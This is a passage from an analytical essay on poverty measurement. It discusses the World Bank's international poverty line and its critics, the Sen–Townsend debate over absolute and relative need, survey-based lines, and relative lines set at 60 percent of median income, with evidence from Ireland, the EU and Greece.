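In 2016 a World Bank commission led by the economist Anthony Atkinson advised the Bank to keep its poverty line unchanged until 2030, the deadline for the United Nations goal of ending extreme poverty, which the UN measures with the Bank's line. The Bank has since changed the line twice. Moatsos sees this as evidence that institutional inertia can keep sound advice on method from being followed.

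The World Bank replies that it changed the data and kept the method. It says the line still represents the typical standard of the poorest countries, as it has since 1990, and that recent prices and surveys measure that standard more accurately. The Bank also continues to publish a legacy series in 2017 prices and lets users of its online database enter any line they like, so anyone who prefers $2.15 can apply it to the newest surveys.

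The legacy series resolves much of the objection for researchers, who know it exists, but it is less help to politicians and newspaper readers, who will see the headline figure. The Bank could also have repeated what it did in 2015, when it adopted the new price data but kept the old national lines. That would have put the line at about $2.46 and removed most of the jump, while still using the better price data.

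Kenny doubts that the method has been as constant as the Bank suggests. The Bank has used a shared value, medians and means, and it has selected countries by the size of their lines, by consumption and by income group. The boundary of the low-income group goes back to a 1989 decision about which countries should get special treatment under the Bank's procurement rules. National lines also vary widely among countries with almost the same income. In 2017 prices, Liberia's was $1.64, while the countries just below and just above it in income had lines of $3.13 and $3.24. Kenny argues that if human needs had a hard floor, the lines of the poorest countries should be closer together. On this view the international line is relative, though it is widely taken to be absolute.

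Kenny also works out what would happen if the Bank used the 2022 method indefinitely, assuming that every low-income country grows by 4 percent a year and none changes its national line. In about twenty years, the Central African Republic and Sierra Leone leave the low-income group, the international line drops from $2.14 to $1.64, and measured global poverty falls sharply. Soon afterwards, Madagascar and Mozambique leave too. Only Burundi is left to determine the line, which returns to $2.14, and measured poverty rises sharply. When Burundi leaves, there are no countries from which to calculate a line, so extreme poverty ends by definition.

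This would happen less abruptly in practice, because the Bank classifies each country by its income group in the year the country set its national line. A country therefore stays on the list until it sets a new line. Azerbaijan had long been a middle-income country when the Bank adopted $2.15, but it still counted as low-income because its line dated from 2001. Even so, as more countries become richer, fewer of them determine the Bank's line, and the Bank will eventually have to choose another basis for it.

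Another objection is that the Bank's approach does not track comparable living standards across countries or over time. The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued this in *How Not to Count the Poor* (2010), and Moatsos makes a similar case. Statisticians design purchasing power parities to compare whole economies and average households, and nobody has shown that a given number of international dollars gives poor people the same standard of living in two countries. Moatsos took poverty lines that European Union researchers had built for each member state by one consistent method, and replaced them with their median, $21.82 a day. The number of poor people fell by 82 percent in Finland and rose by 56 percent in Romania. Poverty rates changed by nearly 7 percentage points on average, when the average rate was about 15 percent. The national lines behind the $3 figure are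 less consistent than the European ones, so the errors there could well be larger.

Atkinson's commission had recommended two remedies, a supplementary count based on the cost of basic needs and a published margin for the total error in the Bank's estimates. The Bank declined the first, saying that it would be "paternalistic and disrespectful" to tell countries how to define poverty. Moatsos finds this hard to accept from an institution whose own line gives very different poverty rates from those that governments publish. The Bank does advise against using its line for policy within a country, and recommends the national line instead. It agreed that publishing the error margin was important but had no plans to do so in the foreseeable future.

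The World Bank has become more open about its calculations. Its *Replicability package for PRWP* (2025) contains the code behind the $3 line and documents how staff identified countries whose official conversion rates looked unreliable and what they used instead. Anyone can now check these judgements, although the Bank still publishes the headline figure without a margin of error.

### A line ten times higher

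Other critics think the line is far too low, whatever its exact value. They start from what economists call the focus axiom, the rule that changes in incomes above the line do not count. This rule explains the result of the slump in the five-person example.

*Raising the Bar* (Pritchett and Viarengo 2026) argues that this rule does most harm when the line is very low. About 2 percent of Indonesians were below $2.15 a day, so a gain for an Indonesian at the third percentile has no effect on global extreme poverty, and neither does a raise for a typical Dane with thirty times as much. Any ordinary measure of social welfare would give much more weight to the Indonesian's gain.

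Pritchett and Viarengo therefore look for an upper limit, a level of consumption above which it is reasonable to stop counting gains. People at that level should have an adequate material standard of living by global standards, and an additional dollar should matter so little to them that ignoring it is a small error. Economists commonly assume that the value of an additional dollar is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is consumption and η is a positive number. With η = 1, a dollar is worth about 30 times as much to someone who consumes $2.15 a day as to the median Dane, who consumes about $65. At $21.50 a day, it is worth about 3 times as much. They apply their criteria to this kind of formula, to the share of spending that goes on food, to six indicators of household living conditions and to a national index of basics. All four support a line of at least $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, ten times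 the Bank's line at the time.

They admit that they chose a factor of ten partly because a round number is easy to remember. It has already caused a difficulty, because ten times the new $3.00 line is $30, while ten times the old line, $21.50, is about $24 in 2021 prices after adjusting for US inflation. They nevertheless treat the change to $3.00 as an ordinary inflation update that leaves their argument intact.

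Max Roser's *Global poverty in an unequal world* (Our World in Data, 2021) also proposed a line of $30 a day, in 2011 prices, but based it on what people in rich countries call poverty. In most of the richer European countries, 60 percent of median income came to between $25 and $38 a day. Germans who were asked below what income a person is poor gave an average answer equivalent to $37.58 a day. On the data available then, 85 percent of the world's people lived below the $30 line. According to an October 2026 note by Our World in Data, about 80 percent are below $30 in today's units.

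The World Bank defended its low line in August 2026. It first disputed that the goal has become too easy. Dozens of countries have extreme poverty rates above 40 percent, and at the usual historical pace they would need at least three generations to get down to 3 percent. The Bank also argued that a higher line would direct attention to richer countries. Relative to population, Slovakia and Hungary have the most people just below a line of $30, and Czechia and Poland have the most just below a line of $45. Low-income countries already get about a hundredth as much media coverage as rich countries. Finally, the Bank argued that the low line reflects how the poorest countries themselves define poverty.

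Roser and Pritchett and Viarengo all want to use a high line alongside the low one, so these arguments do not address their main proposal. Roser himself makes the Bank's point that a headcount at $30 alone would treat someone on $1 a day and someone on $20 as equally poor. Pritchett and Viarengo would address this with a measure that accounts for how far people fall below the line. Under the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke formula with α = 2 and a line of $21.50, a person on $2 a day adds about 170 times as much to the index as a person on $20, so Slovakia and Hungary would add very little to it.

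Even so, a high line makes differences among the very poorest harder to see. With the same formula, tripling a person's consumption from $1 to $3 a day reduces their contribution to the index by less than a fifth. Under a low line, the same change counts as an escape from extreme poverty. This seems to be the best reason for keeping a low line. The argument about attention is weaker, because it is not clear that the line has ever directed much aid. Kenny finds that donors have largely ignored it in deciding where their money goes.

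### The count in 2026

In September 2026, the World Bank estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1 percent of the world's population, were extremely poor in 2024. According to its *Poverty* overview, the Bank projects 811 million, or 9.8 percent, for 2026, compared with around 2.3 billion people in 1990. Rates are now below 5 percent in every region except sub-Saharan Africa, where the rate is 43 percent, and the Bank's region covering the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where poverty is rising.

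People who remain below the line are falling further behind the average person. In November 2026 the World Bank reported that the average person in the world consumed $13 a day in 1990 and consumes $22 now, while the average for the extremely poor rose from $1.80 to $1.95. The gap has grown from about $11 a day to $20.

Part of this contrast comes from using a fixed line. The average for people below $3 a day can never exceed $3, because anyone who rises above the line leaves the group. Hundreds of millions of people in China and India who were extremely poor in 1990 now live on more than $3 a day, and their gains raise the world average but not the average for the extremely poor. The figures therefore do not mean that the poor of 1990 gained only 15 cents. The poorest tenth of the world's people are a better guide to recent progress, because no fixed ceiling limits their average income.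 Their incomes have grown by only 0.1 percent a year over the last decade, so the fixed line does not fully explain the stagnation at the bottom.

The next set of international price data, for 2024, is due in 2027 and will also revise the 2021 conversion rates that the $3 line is based on.

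## Why standards of need rise with income

Richer countries set higher poverty lines, even after adjusting for prices. Our World in Data puts the comparable national lines, in 2021 prices, at $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo, $1.52 in Uganda, $32.45 in the United Kingdom and $43.16 in Norway. A Norwegian with $40 a day counts as poor, although that buys 27 times as much as an income at the Congolese line. Either Norwegians use "poor" to mean a milder hardship, or avoiding the same hardship costs more in Norway.

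### Linen shirts and leather shoes

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith defined "necessaries" as both what people need to stay alive and whatever custom makes it indecent for respectable people, even the poorest, to go without. His best-known example is the linen shirt, in a passage that Ravallion and Chen's *Weakly Relative Poverty* quotes in full. Smith wrote that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of eighteenth-century Europe a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Leather shoes had the same status in England.

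Smith's test was quite strict. Under it, beer and ale were not necessaries in Britain, no matter how many people drank them, because nobody thought it indecent to live without them.

### Townsend's relative deprivation

The sociologist Peter Townsend cited Smith in support of a broader definition. *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (Townsend, 1979) defines people as poor when they lack the resources for the diet, activities and living conditions that are customary in their society, or at least widely encouraged or approved. Their resources are so far below the average that they cannot share in ordinary life. Townsend accepted that, by this definition, a rich country might have more poverty than a less rich one, and that poverty might rise while the economy grew.

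Townsend also argued that adjusting a line for prices could not keep it up to date. Between 1958 and 1964 the cheapest refrigerator in the United States rose from $217 to $261. The new models defrosted themselves and had more freezer space, so the official price index, which allowed for such improvements, recorded an 11 percent fall in price. But by 1964 a family could no longer buy a refrigerator for $217.

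For want of a better criterion, Townsend suggested adjusting the standard of sufficiency by the average rise or fall in real incomes. This gives the poverty line an income elasticity of 1.

### Sen's reply

Amartya Sen agreed that the cost of necessities rises with prosperity, but did not accept that this makes poverty relative. He used the example of a bicycle to distinguish four things that people often confuse. The bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. It gives its owner a capability, the ability to get around. The fourth is the pleasure the owner may or may not take in that ability. Sen identified the standard of living with the capability. A bicycle does not help someone who cannot ride it, and a person who cannot get around does not have a high standard of living just because they are cheerful.

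Poverty is then absolute in capabilities but often relative in commodities. Smith's labourer needs the shirt to avoid shame, rather than to be less ashamed than his neighbours, but the clothing this requires depends on what they wear.

Sen thought that the goods needed for some capabilities, such as adequate nutrition, differ little between rich and poor communities, while those needed for others, such as self-respect or taking part in community life, differ enormously. Physical needs make up most of the cost of escaping poverty in a poor country, but in a rich country most people have already met them, and social needs make up most of the cost. If Sen is right, poverty lines should hardly rise with income among the poorest countries but rise steeply among the richest.

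Children in rich and poor countries alike need to be educated, but those in rich countries may need more goods for it. Sen repeated Theo Cooper's suggestion, from an unpublished paper, that a child in Western Europe or North America might be unable to follow the school programme without a television at home, while a child in Tanzania could manage without one.

Whether the British and Tanzanian children have the same need depends on how the need is defined. The British child may well learn to read and do arithmetic at a given level without a television, but needs one to keep up with the class. That class may be learning more than the Tanzanian one, and Sen allowed that the television might leave the British child better educated. Part of the extra spending may therefore buy the same capability in a richer setting, and part may buy a higher level of it.

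Sen's argument is strongest when other people's purchases take away a cheaper option. If most families own cars, bus services may be poor, and a family without a car cannot reach places that it could have reached in a poorer society. If most families have freezers, food shops may change in ways that make it hard to live without a freezer. In these cases, the cost of meeting the need rises even if nobody aspires to more.

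Shame is a more awkward test of need because, as Peacock points out, the capability view allows for an "affluent poor", people who are well off by any ordinary standard but still cannot appear without shame in their own community. Sen thought it absurd to call people poor because they could buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two, but their shame could be real if their neighbours looked down on them for it. Excluding such cases requires deciding whose opinion counts and what sort of shame matters, and the criterion of "avoiding shame" does not specify either.

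### The exchange of 1985

Townsend published a rejoinder in 1985 that, according to Dunn's *Necessities Laid Bare* (2021), conceded nothing. Townsend argued that society, and especially the state, "manufactures" needs while allocating the resources to meet them. He thought Sen underestimated these needs because of an individualism rooted in neoclassical economics. Sen replied in the same journal that November, in *A Sociological Approach to the Measurement of Poverty* (1985).

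Sen and Townsend agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sen had already accepted Townsend's "thoroughgoing relativity" in the goods and income that people need. They disagreed about what happens when all incomes rise in the same proportion. The people at the bottom are better off if food and shelter cost roughly the same as before, but not if new needs grow as fast as incomes.

Dunn traces the first view to the German writer Wilhelm Schulz, whom Karl Marx quoted. Schulz imagined a country where output per head grows by a third in ten years while a worker's pay stays the same, and concluded that the worker has become a third poorer. (Relative to the average, the fall is a quarter.) Smith, by contrast, believed that economic growth improved labourers' lives. Dunn therefore argues that Townsend was wrong to claim Smith as a forerunner, and this seems fair. Smith's linen shirt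 example shows that the line should rise with living standards, but not that it should do so in proportion.

Ravallion and Chen use a general formula to show how much a proportional line assumes. In a simple version of it, a person's welfare W depends on their income Y and on how that income compares with the national mean M:

W = (1 − s) ln Y + s ln (Y/M)

Here s is the weight on relative position, between 0 and 1. The income that secures a given level of welfare is proportional to M raised to the power s, so s is also the elasticity of the poverty line with respect to M. An elasticity of 1 means that people care only about their relative position and not about income itself, which Ravallion and Chen find implausible.

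Another argument, of the kind Sen makes, rests on the cost of taking part in society rather than on what people enjoy. It would justify a poverty line proportional to mean income only if that cost were also proportional to mean income, and so close to zero in a very poor country. But very poor people spend a good deal on festivals and celebrations. In Yemen, people chew qat, a mild stimulant, at the sessions where they discuss local affairs, and refusing it amounts to accepting ostracism.

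Hick (2014), in *Poverty as Capability Deprivation*, argues that when relative income lines give counter-intuitive results, those results follow from Townsend's concept of poverty and not from a fault in the measurement.

### National lines and family budgets

National poverty lines vary across countries roughly as Sen's argument implies. Their elasticity with respect to income is close to 0 among the poorest countries and close to 1 among the richest. But many rich countries set their lines as a share of median income, so those lines would rise with income even if needs did not.

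Lines that governments build from lists of needs are better evidence. *Societal Poverty* (Jolliffe and Prydz, 2017) cites a comparison in which such lines ranged from $0.63 to more than $9 a day in 2005 prices, with higher lines in better-off countries. Governments also raise these lines as their countries grow. In 2011 India raised its urban line by more than 40 percent in real terms, from 33 to 47 rupees a day, and its rural line by about 19 percent. China raised its rural line by more than 75 percent. Nepal also raised its line in 2011, after keeping its real value constant for 15 years.

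Income explains only part of the differences, though, as the wide spread of lines among the World Bank's low-income countries shows.

Ravallion and Chen's study of Malawi suggests why income might affect standards of need so little among the very poor. They report that very poor people seemed to gain more from having better-off friends and neighbours than they lost by comparing themselves with them. At higher incomes, the loss from comparison was greater than the gain.

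Fisher (1995), in *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?*, collects evidence from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia that experts who thought they were pricing a fixed minimum set it higher over time. An American subsistence budget of 1908 allowed a family of four 21.7 pounds of meat, milk and other high-protein food a week, and four rooms without electricity. A comparable 1960 budget allowed 54.7 pounds, five rooms, electricity for lights, a refrigerator and an iron, and 520 "carfares" a year. In 1960 prices, the cost rose from $1,360 to $2,660.

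The economist Robert Kilpatrick analysed about 60 American budgets from 1905 to 1960, which an earlier researcher had sorted into three levels. For every 1 percent rise in real income per person, the cost of "minimum subsistence" rose by 0.75 percent, "minimum adequacy" by 0.88 percent and "minimum comfort" by almost exactly 1 percent. This fits Sen's distinction, because a comfort budget contains more of the goods whose necessity depends on what others have.

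Fisher identifies three ways in which a minimum standard of living becomes more expensive. New goods spread from the rich to everyone else, and people come to see them as necessities. Society reorganises around those goods, as when car ownership and suburbs weaken public transport. And the law raises standards, for example by requiring indoor plumbing in every house, which adds to the rent.

### How much does a family need to get along?

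Experts might revise their lists because they read one another's work, but members of the public are less likely to be influenced by earlier estimates. Since 1946 the Gallup Poll has repeatedly asked Americans for the smallest weekly amount that a family of four needs "to get along in this community". Few respondents could know what people had answered ten years earlier, let alone adjust it for inflation. The question does not mention poverty, and the average answer is higher than the official poverty line.

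Kilpatrick, Irving Leveson, Lee Rainwater and Denton Vaughan have analyzed the answers, and Fisher reviews their work. All four find that the amount rises in real terms as the country grows richer, but they disagree about how fast.

| Analysis | Years covered | Rise in the answer per 1 percent rise in income |
|---|---|---|
| Kilpatrick | 1957–1971 | About 0.6 percent |
| Leveson | 1947–1973 | 0.65 to 0.67 percent |
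| Rainwater | 1950–1986 | About 1 percent |
| Vaughan, income before tax | 1947–1989 | 0.65 percent |
| Vaughan, income after tax | 1947–1989 | 0.80 percent |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of statistics. Rainwater used the mean answer and compared it with measures such as average consumption per couple, while Kilpatrick and Leveson used published medians. Vaughan's two results come from the same answers and differ only in whether income is measured before or after tax. Answers to a similar Australian question, about what a family needs "to keep in health and live decently", give elasticities between 0.53 and 0.85.

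These differences matter over long periods. Real median family income in the United States has roughly doubled since 1963. If the official line had followed that growth from its 1963 value with an elasticity of 0.6, it would be about $41,500 for a family of four in 2025, compared with $55,000 at an elasticity of 1. The lower figure is very close to the $41,701 Supplemental line for renters, which statisticians derive from spending, not opinion. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that an elasticity well below 1 is not unreasonable.

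British surveys point to a still lower elasticity. In 1983 Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley began asking people which items on a list were necessities. In *Poor Britain* (1985), they proposed defining need by public consensus, and in practice an item counts if a majority of respondents choose it. According to Dunn, real median income rose by 77 percent between 1983 and 2012, but only one item gained majority support and still had it in 2012. This was the telephone, which rose from 43 to 77 percent according to PSE UK's *Trends in attitudes to necessities 1983 to 2012*.

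Dunn adds that more than half of respondents in Benin, Gabon, Liberia and Mali said electricity, a radio and being able to buy a television were necessities, although average income in each country was far below Britain's. Such lists understate how much the cost of necessities varies, because they leave out prices. A home is a necessity in both Mali and Britain, but people in Britain probably have a more expensive one in mind. Even so, needs would be proportional to income only if these differences in quality were very large.

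### The Leyden method

People with more money tend to say they need more. If a survey simply averages everyone's answers, the result will depend partly on how many rich people took part.

Goedhart, Halberstadt and colleagues (1977), in *The poverty line*, found a way around this, which became known as the Leyden method. They asked heads of families what they considered a minimal income for their own family. The stated minimum rose with actual income and with family size, and the relationship was a straight line in logarithms. For families of one size, with m for the stated minimum and y for actual income,

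ln m = a + b ln y

where b is between 0 and 1. Suppose that b is 0.5 and that the equation works out as m = 40 × √y. A family with €900 a month says that it needs €1,200, and a family with €2,500 says that it needs €2,000. At €1,600 the stated minimum and the actual income are the same. Goedhart and colleagues take that income as the poverty line. In symbols, it is the y for which

ln y = a / (1 − b)

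The idea is that families at this income know from experience what it is like to live on the minimum, while richer and poorer families are guessing. (Later writers often call this the "subjective poverty line" and reserve the name "Leyden line" for a related method, which derives a line from people's ratings of different incomes.)

The coefficient b measures how much a family's answer rises with its own income, not how much the line rises with the country's income. If everyone becomes richer and the equation stays the same, each family names a higher minimum, but the stated minimum still equals income at €1,600. The line rises only if families with unchanged incomes also start to say they need more because those around them have more. If this effect adds a term c ln M to the equation, where M is average income, the elasticity of the line with respect to M is c / (1 − b).

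Ravallion and Chen cite Aldi Hagenaars and Bernard van Praag's 1985 estimate of 0.51 for eight European countries. If b were 0.5, c would be only about 0.25. When the country became 10 percent richer, a family whose own income had not changed would raise its stated minimum by about 2.5 percent, and the line would rise by about 5 percent.

### When people get used to less

If stated needs rise with income, they may also fall with it. If the elasticity were 0.6 in both directions, a 20 percent fall in incomes would lower the poverty line by about 12.5 percent. Some people would then no longer be counted as poor because they, or their neighbours, had grown used to hardship.

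This is a form of Sen's objection to judging a life by how a person feels about it. "A grumbling rich man may well be less happy than a contented peasant", Sen wrote in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, but that does not make the peasant's standard of living higher. In later work on adaptation, Sen developed the point by arguing that people deprived for a long time often limit their wishes to what seems possible, so their contentment is weak evidence that they have enough. The Dutch famine in the winter of 1944–45 shows how a standard that moved with conditions could fail. Most of the population was short of food, but, as Sen noted, their needs had not fallen.

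Townsend distrusted public opinion too, but for a different reason. He wrote that perceptions of deprivation "lag behind material progress or are distorted by class and other vested ...". On this view, the public asks for too little even in good times. David Gordon, another British poverty researcher, has worried that poverty lines based on public opinion are too high for politicians to take seriously. Sarlo (2007) quotes Gordon's conclusion that measures of poverty should not depend on how respondents see their own circumstances.

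Mack and Lansley rejected the idea that needs exist outside "people's feelings and experiences". They thought Townsend's work showed a great deal about inequality but nothing about poverty. They have a point, because experts' own habits also influence what they list as needs. Townsend himself had complained that Seebohm Rowntree, who studied poverty in York from 1899, allowed for newspapers but not cosmetics without explaining why.

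The Leyden method partly answers Sen. It assumes that poorer families will name lower minimums, and corrects for this by using only the point where the stated minimum equals actual income. But if people at every income lower their expectations together, their stated minimums all fall, and so does the poverty line.

The University of Bristol's *Deprivation of necessities has become more widespread in Britain since 1999* reports that support for counting many items as necessities had fallen substantially by 2012. It concludes that people had lowered their idea of the minimum in response to austerity. Support fell most for items on which opinion had already been divided, and people continued to give priority to the more basic ones.

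Dunn doubts this explanation because real median income was 11 percent higher in 2011/12 than in 1998/99. But incomes hardly grew in the second half of that period, and people may have been responding to insecurity as much as to income.

Groups who discuss a minimum in depth seem to have changed their views less. Davis (2012) reports that public panels showed signs of thrift during the recession, but that their idea of an acceptable minimum had not fundamentally changed since 2008. In the United States, Leveson found that unemployment had no significant effect on the Gallup answers from 1947 to 1973, though there was no long slump in those years. Canadian answers from 1973 to 1985 tended somewhat to rise and fall with median income. The evidence for adaptation is mixed, and almost all of it comes from rich countries in fairly mild downturns.

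When the amount that families say they need falls, they may have adapted to having less, or their needs may cost less to meet. For example, if fewer families own cars and the buses return, getting to work costs less. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the answers alone, but they can also ask what people are able to do. If the stated amount falls while more families skip meals or keep their children home from school, they are probably getting used to less.

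## Lines at 60 percent of median income, moving and frozen

The European Union and the United Kingdom set their main poverty lines by taking 60 percent of median income, rather than by asking people how much they need. The lines therefore rise and fall with the median, whatever causes it to change.

### From household income to a poverty rate

In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) computes the line from a yearly survey, which covered 16,299 households in 2024/25. DWP's *How low income is measured in households below average income* describes the steps. Statisticians add up a household's income from all sources after tax. They equivalise it by dividing it by the sum of the members' weights, which are 0.67 for the first adult, 0.33 for each other person aged 14 or over and 0.2 for each younger child. These are Eurostat's weights divided by 1.5, so that a couple counts as 1.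 On £300 a week, a couple has an equivalised income of £300, a couple with two small children has £214 and a person living alone has £448. The statisticians assign this figure to every member of the household, find the median for the whole population, set the line at 60 percent of it and count the people below.

The median in 2024/25 was £719 a week, which puts the line at £431 for a couple. Applying the weights for household size and composition gives £604 for a couple with two small children and £289 for someone living alone. According to DWP's *Households Below Average Income* (2026), 16 percent of people fell below the line. DWP also measures income after housing costs, which take a larger share of low incomes. On that measure, the median was £623 and the poverty rate was 20 percent. Both rates rose slightly from the year before, but the margin of error is up to 2 percentage points either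 way, so the rise could be due to chance.

Eurostat follows the same steps for each member state. The EU rate is the share of all EU residents below their own country's line. Atkinson, Guio and Marlier (2015), in *Monitoring the evolution of income poverty and real incomes over time*, put it at 16.9 percent for incomes in 2011, and it was still about 16 percent in 2024. Someone below the line in a rich member state may have a higher income than someone above it in a poor one. Eurostat therefore recommends, in its *EU statistics on income and living conditions (EU-SILC) methodology*, looking at the purchasing power of each country's line as well as its rate.

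### Why the median, and why 60 percent

A few very high incomes can move the mean, and surveys measure those incomes badly. Suppose the richest of the five people in the earlier example sees their income rise from 60 dollars a day to 160, and nobody else's income changes. The mean rises from 19.20 dollars to 39.20, and a line at 60 percent of the mean rises from 11.52 dollars to 23.52, so the person on 20 dollars now counts as poor. The median is still 10 dollars, so a line at 60 percent of the median stays at 6 dollars.

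Whelan, Layte and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring Poverty Trends in Ireland*, prefer the median for this reason, though they see a case for the mean because the incomes of the rich may be relevant to who can take part in society. The choice affected the trend they found, since the share of Irish people below half of mean income fell from 19.3 to 18.4 percent between 1998 and 2001, while the share below 60 percent of the median rose from 19.8 to 21.9 percent.

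Poverty can be eliminated even when the line is relative. If five people have incomes of 7, 8, 10, 20 and 60 dollars, the median is 10 dollars, the line is 6 dollars, and nobody is poor. The poverty rate can never exceed 50 percent, however badly a country is doing, because everyone at or above the median is above the line.

The figure of 60 percent is a convention. A committee of officials from the member states recommended it in 2001, when the EU was drawing up common social indicators. Whelan and colleagues recount that the committee added the shares below 40, 50 and 70 percent as secondary indicators. It did not want to call everyone below the main line poor, and the EU settled on "at risk of poverty". One technical reason Eurostat gives for not setting the line much lower is that the data are less reliable near the bottom of the distribution. The methodology report for DWP's *Households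 Below Average Income* (2026) warns that the households with the lowest reported incomes may not have the lowest living standards.

The poverty rate depends heavily on the percentage of the median chosen as the line. In Ireland in 1999, 4 percent of people had incomes below 40 percent of the median, 11 percent below 50 percent, 18 percent below 60 percent and 28 percent below 70 percent. Atkinson and colleagues estimate that in the EU the poverty rate is roughly proportional to the line raised to the power 2.5. Moving the line from 60 to 63 percent of the median would then raise a poverty rate of 17 percent to about 19 percent.

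### The boom and the slump again

At the start of the five-person example, the median is 10 dollars, so the line is 6 dollars and the two people on 2 and 4 dollars are poor. The table applies two lines to the boom, which doubles every income, and to the slump, which halves the three highest. The first line is always 60 percent of the current median, and the second, an anchored line, stays at 6 dollars in real terms.

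| | Start | Case A: boom | Case B: slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| **Moving line** | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Number below it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Poverty gap | 20% | 20% | 6.7% |
| **Frozen line** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Number below it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Poverty gap | 20% | 6.7% | 23.3% |

With the moving line, the boom leaves poverty unchanged and the slump halves it. Person 2 has 4 dollars a day before and after the slump but is no longer poor, because the line has dropped from 6 dollars to 3. Person 3 has lost half of a modest income but is still well above the line.

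The result for the boom holds whenever all incomes change in the same proportion. A person with income y is poor if y < 0.6M, where M is the median. If every income is multiplied by the same number k, whether k is 2 or one half, the condition becomes ky < 0.6kM, which is true of exactly the same people. The poverty gap does not change either, because it depends only on the ratio of each income to the line. The relative rate changes only when incomes near the line and incomes in the middle grow at different speeds. If incomes in the middle fall fastest, the rate can fall even though nobody's income rises.

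For an anchored line, what matters is how far the median has moved since the base year. With both medians in real terms,

anchored line as a share of today's median = 0.6 × (median in the base year / median today)

The frozen line falls to 30 percent of the current median in the boom and rises to 120 percent in the slump. More than half of the group can therefore be poor in the slump, which is impossible under the moving line.

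### Ireland from 1994 to 2001

Ireland's boom looked a lot like case A, except that incomes at the bottom grew more slowly than those in the middle. Layte, Nolan and Whelan (2015), in *Explaining Poverty Trends in Ireland During the Boom*, report that the median rose by 97 percent between 1994 and 2001 while prices rose by 22 percent. That is a real increase of about 61 percent, though they put it at over 75 percent, apparently by subtracting 22 from 97. The 60 percent line for a single adult rose from €83 a week to €164. A line frozen in 1994 and adjusted only for prices would have reached about €102, or 37 percent of the 2001 median.

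In 1994, 16 percent of people in Ireland had incomes below 60 percent of the median. By 2001, the share was 22 percent using the line that moved with the median and about 2 percent using the line frozen in 1994.

Both changes have the same cause. Unemployment fell sharply and the purchasing power of benefits rose, by over 20 percent for the main unemployment payment. But wages grew faster and raised the median, so people living on benefits could buy more every year and still fall further below the line. The poverty gap rose from 2.4 to 5.2 percent.

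Social Justice Ireland (2021) reports that the share of people over 65 below the moving line rose from 5.9 percent in 1994 to 44.1 percent in 2001, although pensions had gone up in real terms by more than unemployment payments. Irish benefits are mostly flat-rate, so many people have nearly the same income, and a small change in the median can reclassify a large part of a group. In 1994 only 7 percent of people living alone, many of them elderly, were below 60 percent of the median, but 40 percent were below 70 percent, so a third of the group was just above the line. By 2001 most of that third had fallen below the line, and the figures were 47 and 51 percent.

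*Has Ireland's Rising Tide Benefited Its Poor* (Kenworthy 2008) uses Ireland to argue that a relative rate should not be the headline measure of poverty. Between 1987 and 2000 the employment rate rose from 52 to 66 percent, the share of working-age households with nobody in work fell by more than half, and pay at the bottom improved. The relative poverty rate rose over the same years, and Kenworthy objected that such a measure depends too much on the distribution of income and too little on its level.

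The frozen line also had a problem, because fewer and fewer people fell below it. Measured against the 1994 line, Irish poverty would have virtually disappeared by 2004, according to the Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice's *Poverty and Inequality*. With a line frozen in 1987, this would have happened even sooner. About one in five people had less than half the mean income in 1987, but by 2001 only 1 percent had less than that amount in real terms.

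Irish researchers also had a third measure, "consistent poverty", which counts people who are below the relative line and lack at least one of eight basic items because they cannot afford it. Like poverty under the frozen line, it fell, but by much less, from 8.3 to 4.1 percent. It seems the most believable of the three figures for hardship. But its list of items was also becoming outdated. Few people still lacked the eight items, and the list did not include a telephone, central heating or a car, which many Irish people had come to regard as necessities.

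### Europe after 2008

In a slump, unlike in a period of growth, the moving line makes the poverty trend look better than the frozen line does. Atkinson and colleagues report that in the 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004, the poverty rate measured against a line frozen in 2007 rose from 16.4 to 19.0 percent by 2012. The rate measured against the moving line rose by 0.4 percentage points.

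Greece is the extreme case. Andriopoulou, Kanavitsa and Tsakloglou (2020), in *Decomposing Poverty in Hard Times*, found that average equivalised income fell by 42 percent between 2009 and 2014. The relative poverty rate was 19.8 percent in both 2007 and 2016, and in between it rose by only about three percentage points, or 15 percent of its initial value. With the line frozen at its 2007 level, 48 percent of Greeks were poor in 2013. A rate based on 60 percent of the current median could hardly have risen that high, because it cannot exceed 50 percent.

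Income surveys take a year or more to appear, so Leventi and Matsaganis (2013), in *Distributional Implications of the Crisis in Greece in 2009-2012*, simulated the effects of job losses, wage cuts and new taxes on Greek households while the crisis was still going on. Their results show the same split between the moving and frozen lines.

| | Moving line | Frozen line | Frozen in |
|---|---|---|---|
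| Ireland, 1994–2001 | 16% → 22% | 16% → 2% | 1994 |
| EU-15, 2007–2012 | 16.4% → 16.8% | 16.4% → 19.0% | 2007 |
| Greece, 2009–2012 (simulated) | 20.0% → 21.3% | 20.0% → 37.0% | 2009 |

The relative poverty rate in Greece stayed stable, but households' relative positions changed a good deal. Unemployment rose from 7.8 percent in 2008 to 27.5 percent in 2013, and the country had no benefit of last resort, so households with unemployed members fell far behind. Households headed by pensioners moved up relative to the rest, although their living standards also fell considerably, so a pensioner could rise above the moving line with less money than before.

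Some of this shows up in a relative measure that also accounts for how far people are below the line. In 2016 the Greek headcount was back at its 2007 level, but the poverty gap was 24 percent higher, and the index with α = 2, which gives most weight to the poorest, was 45 percent higher. Using a headcount weakened the relative measure here at least as much as using a moving line did.

Relative poverty can rise or fall in a recession. Between 2008 and 2011 it rose by more than 2 percentage points in Greece and Spain, because incomes at the bottom fell faster than the median. In Latvia the relative rate moved in the same direction as real incomes, so it would have misled anyone using it alone to judge living standards. It rose by about 3 points between 2005 and 2008, when real incomes per person grew by 38 percent, and fell by more than 2 points between 2008 and 2011, when real incomes fell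 by a large amount.

Not every rise in relative poverty can be dismissed as a side effect of growth. Germany's rate rose from 12.5 to 15.5 percent between 2005 and 2008, while real incomes were stagnating.

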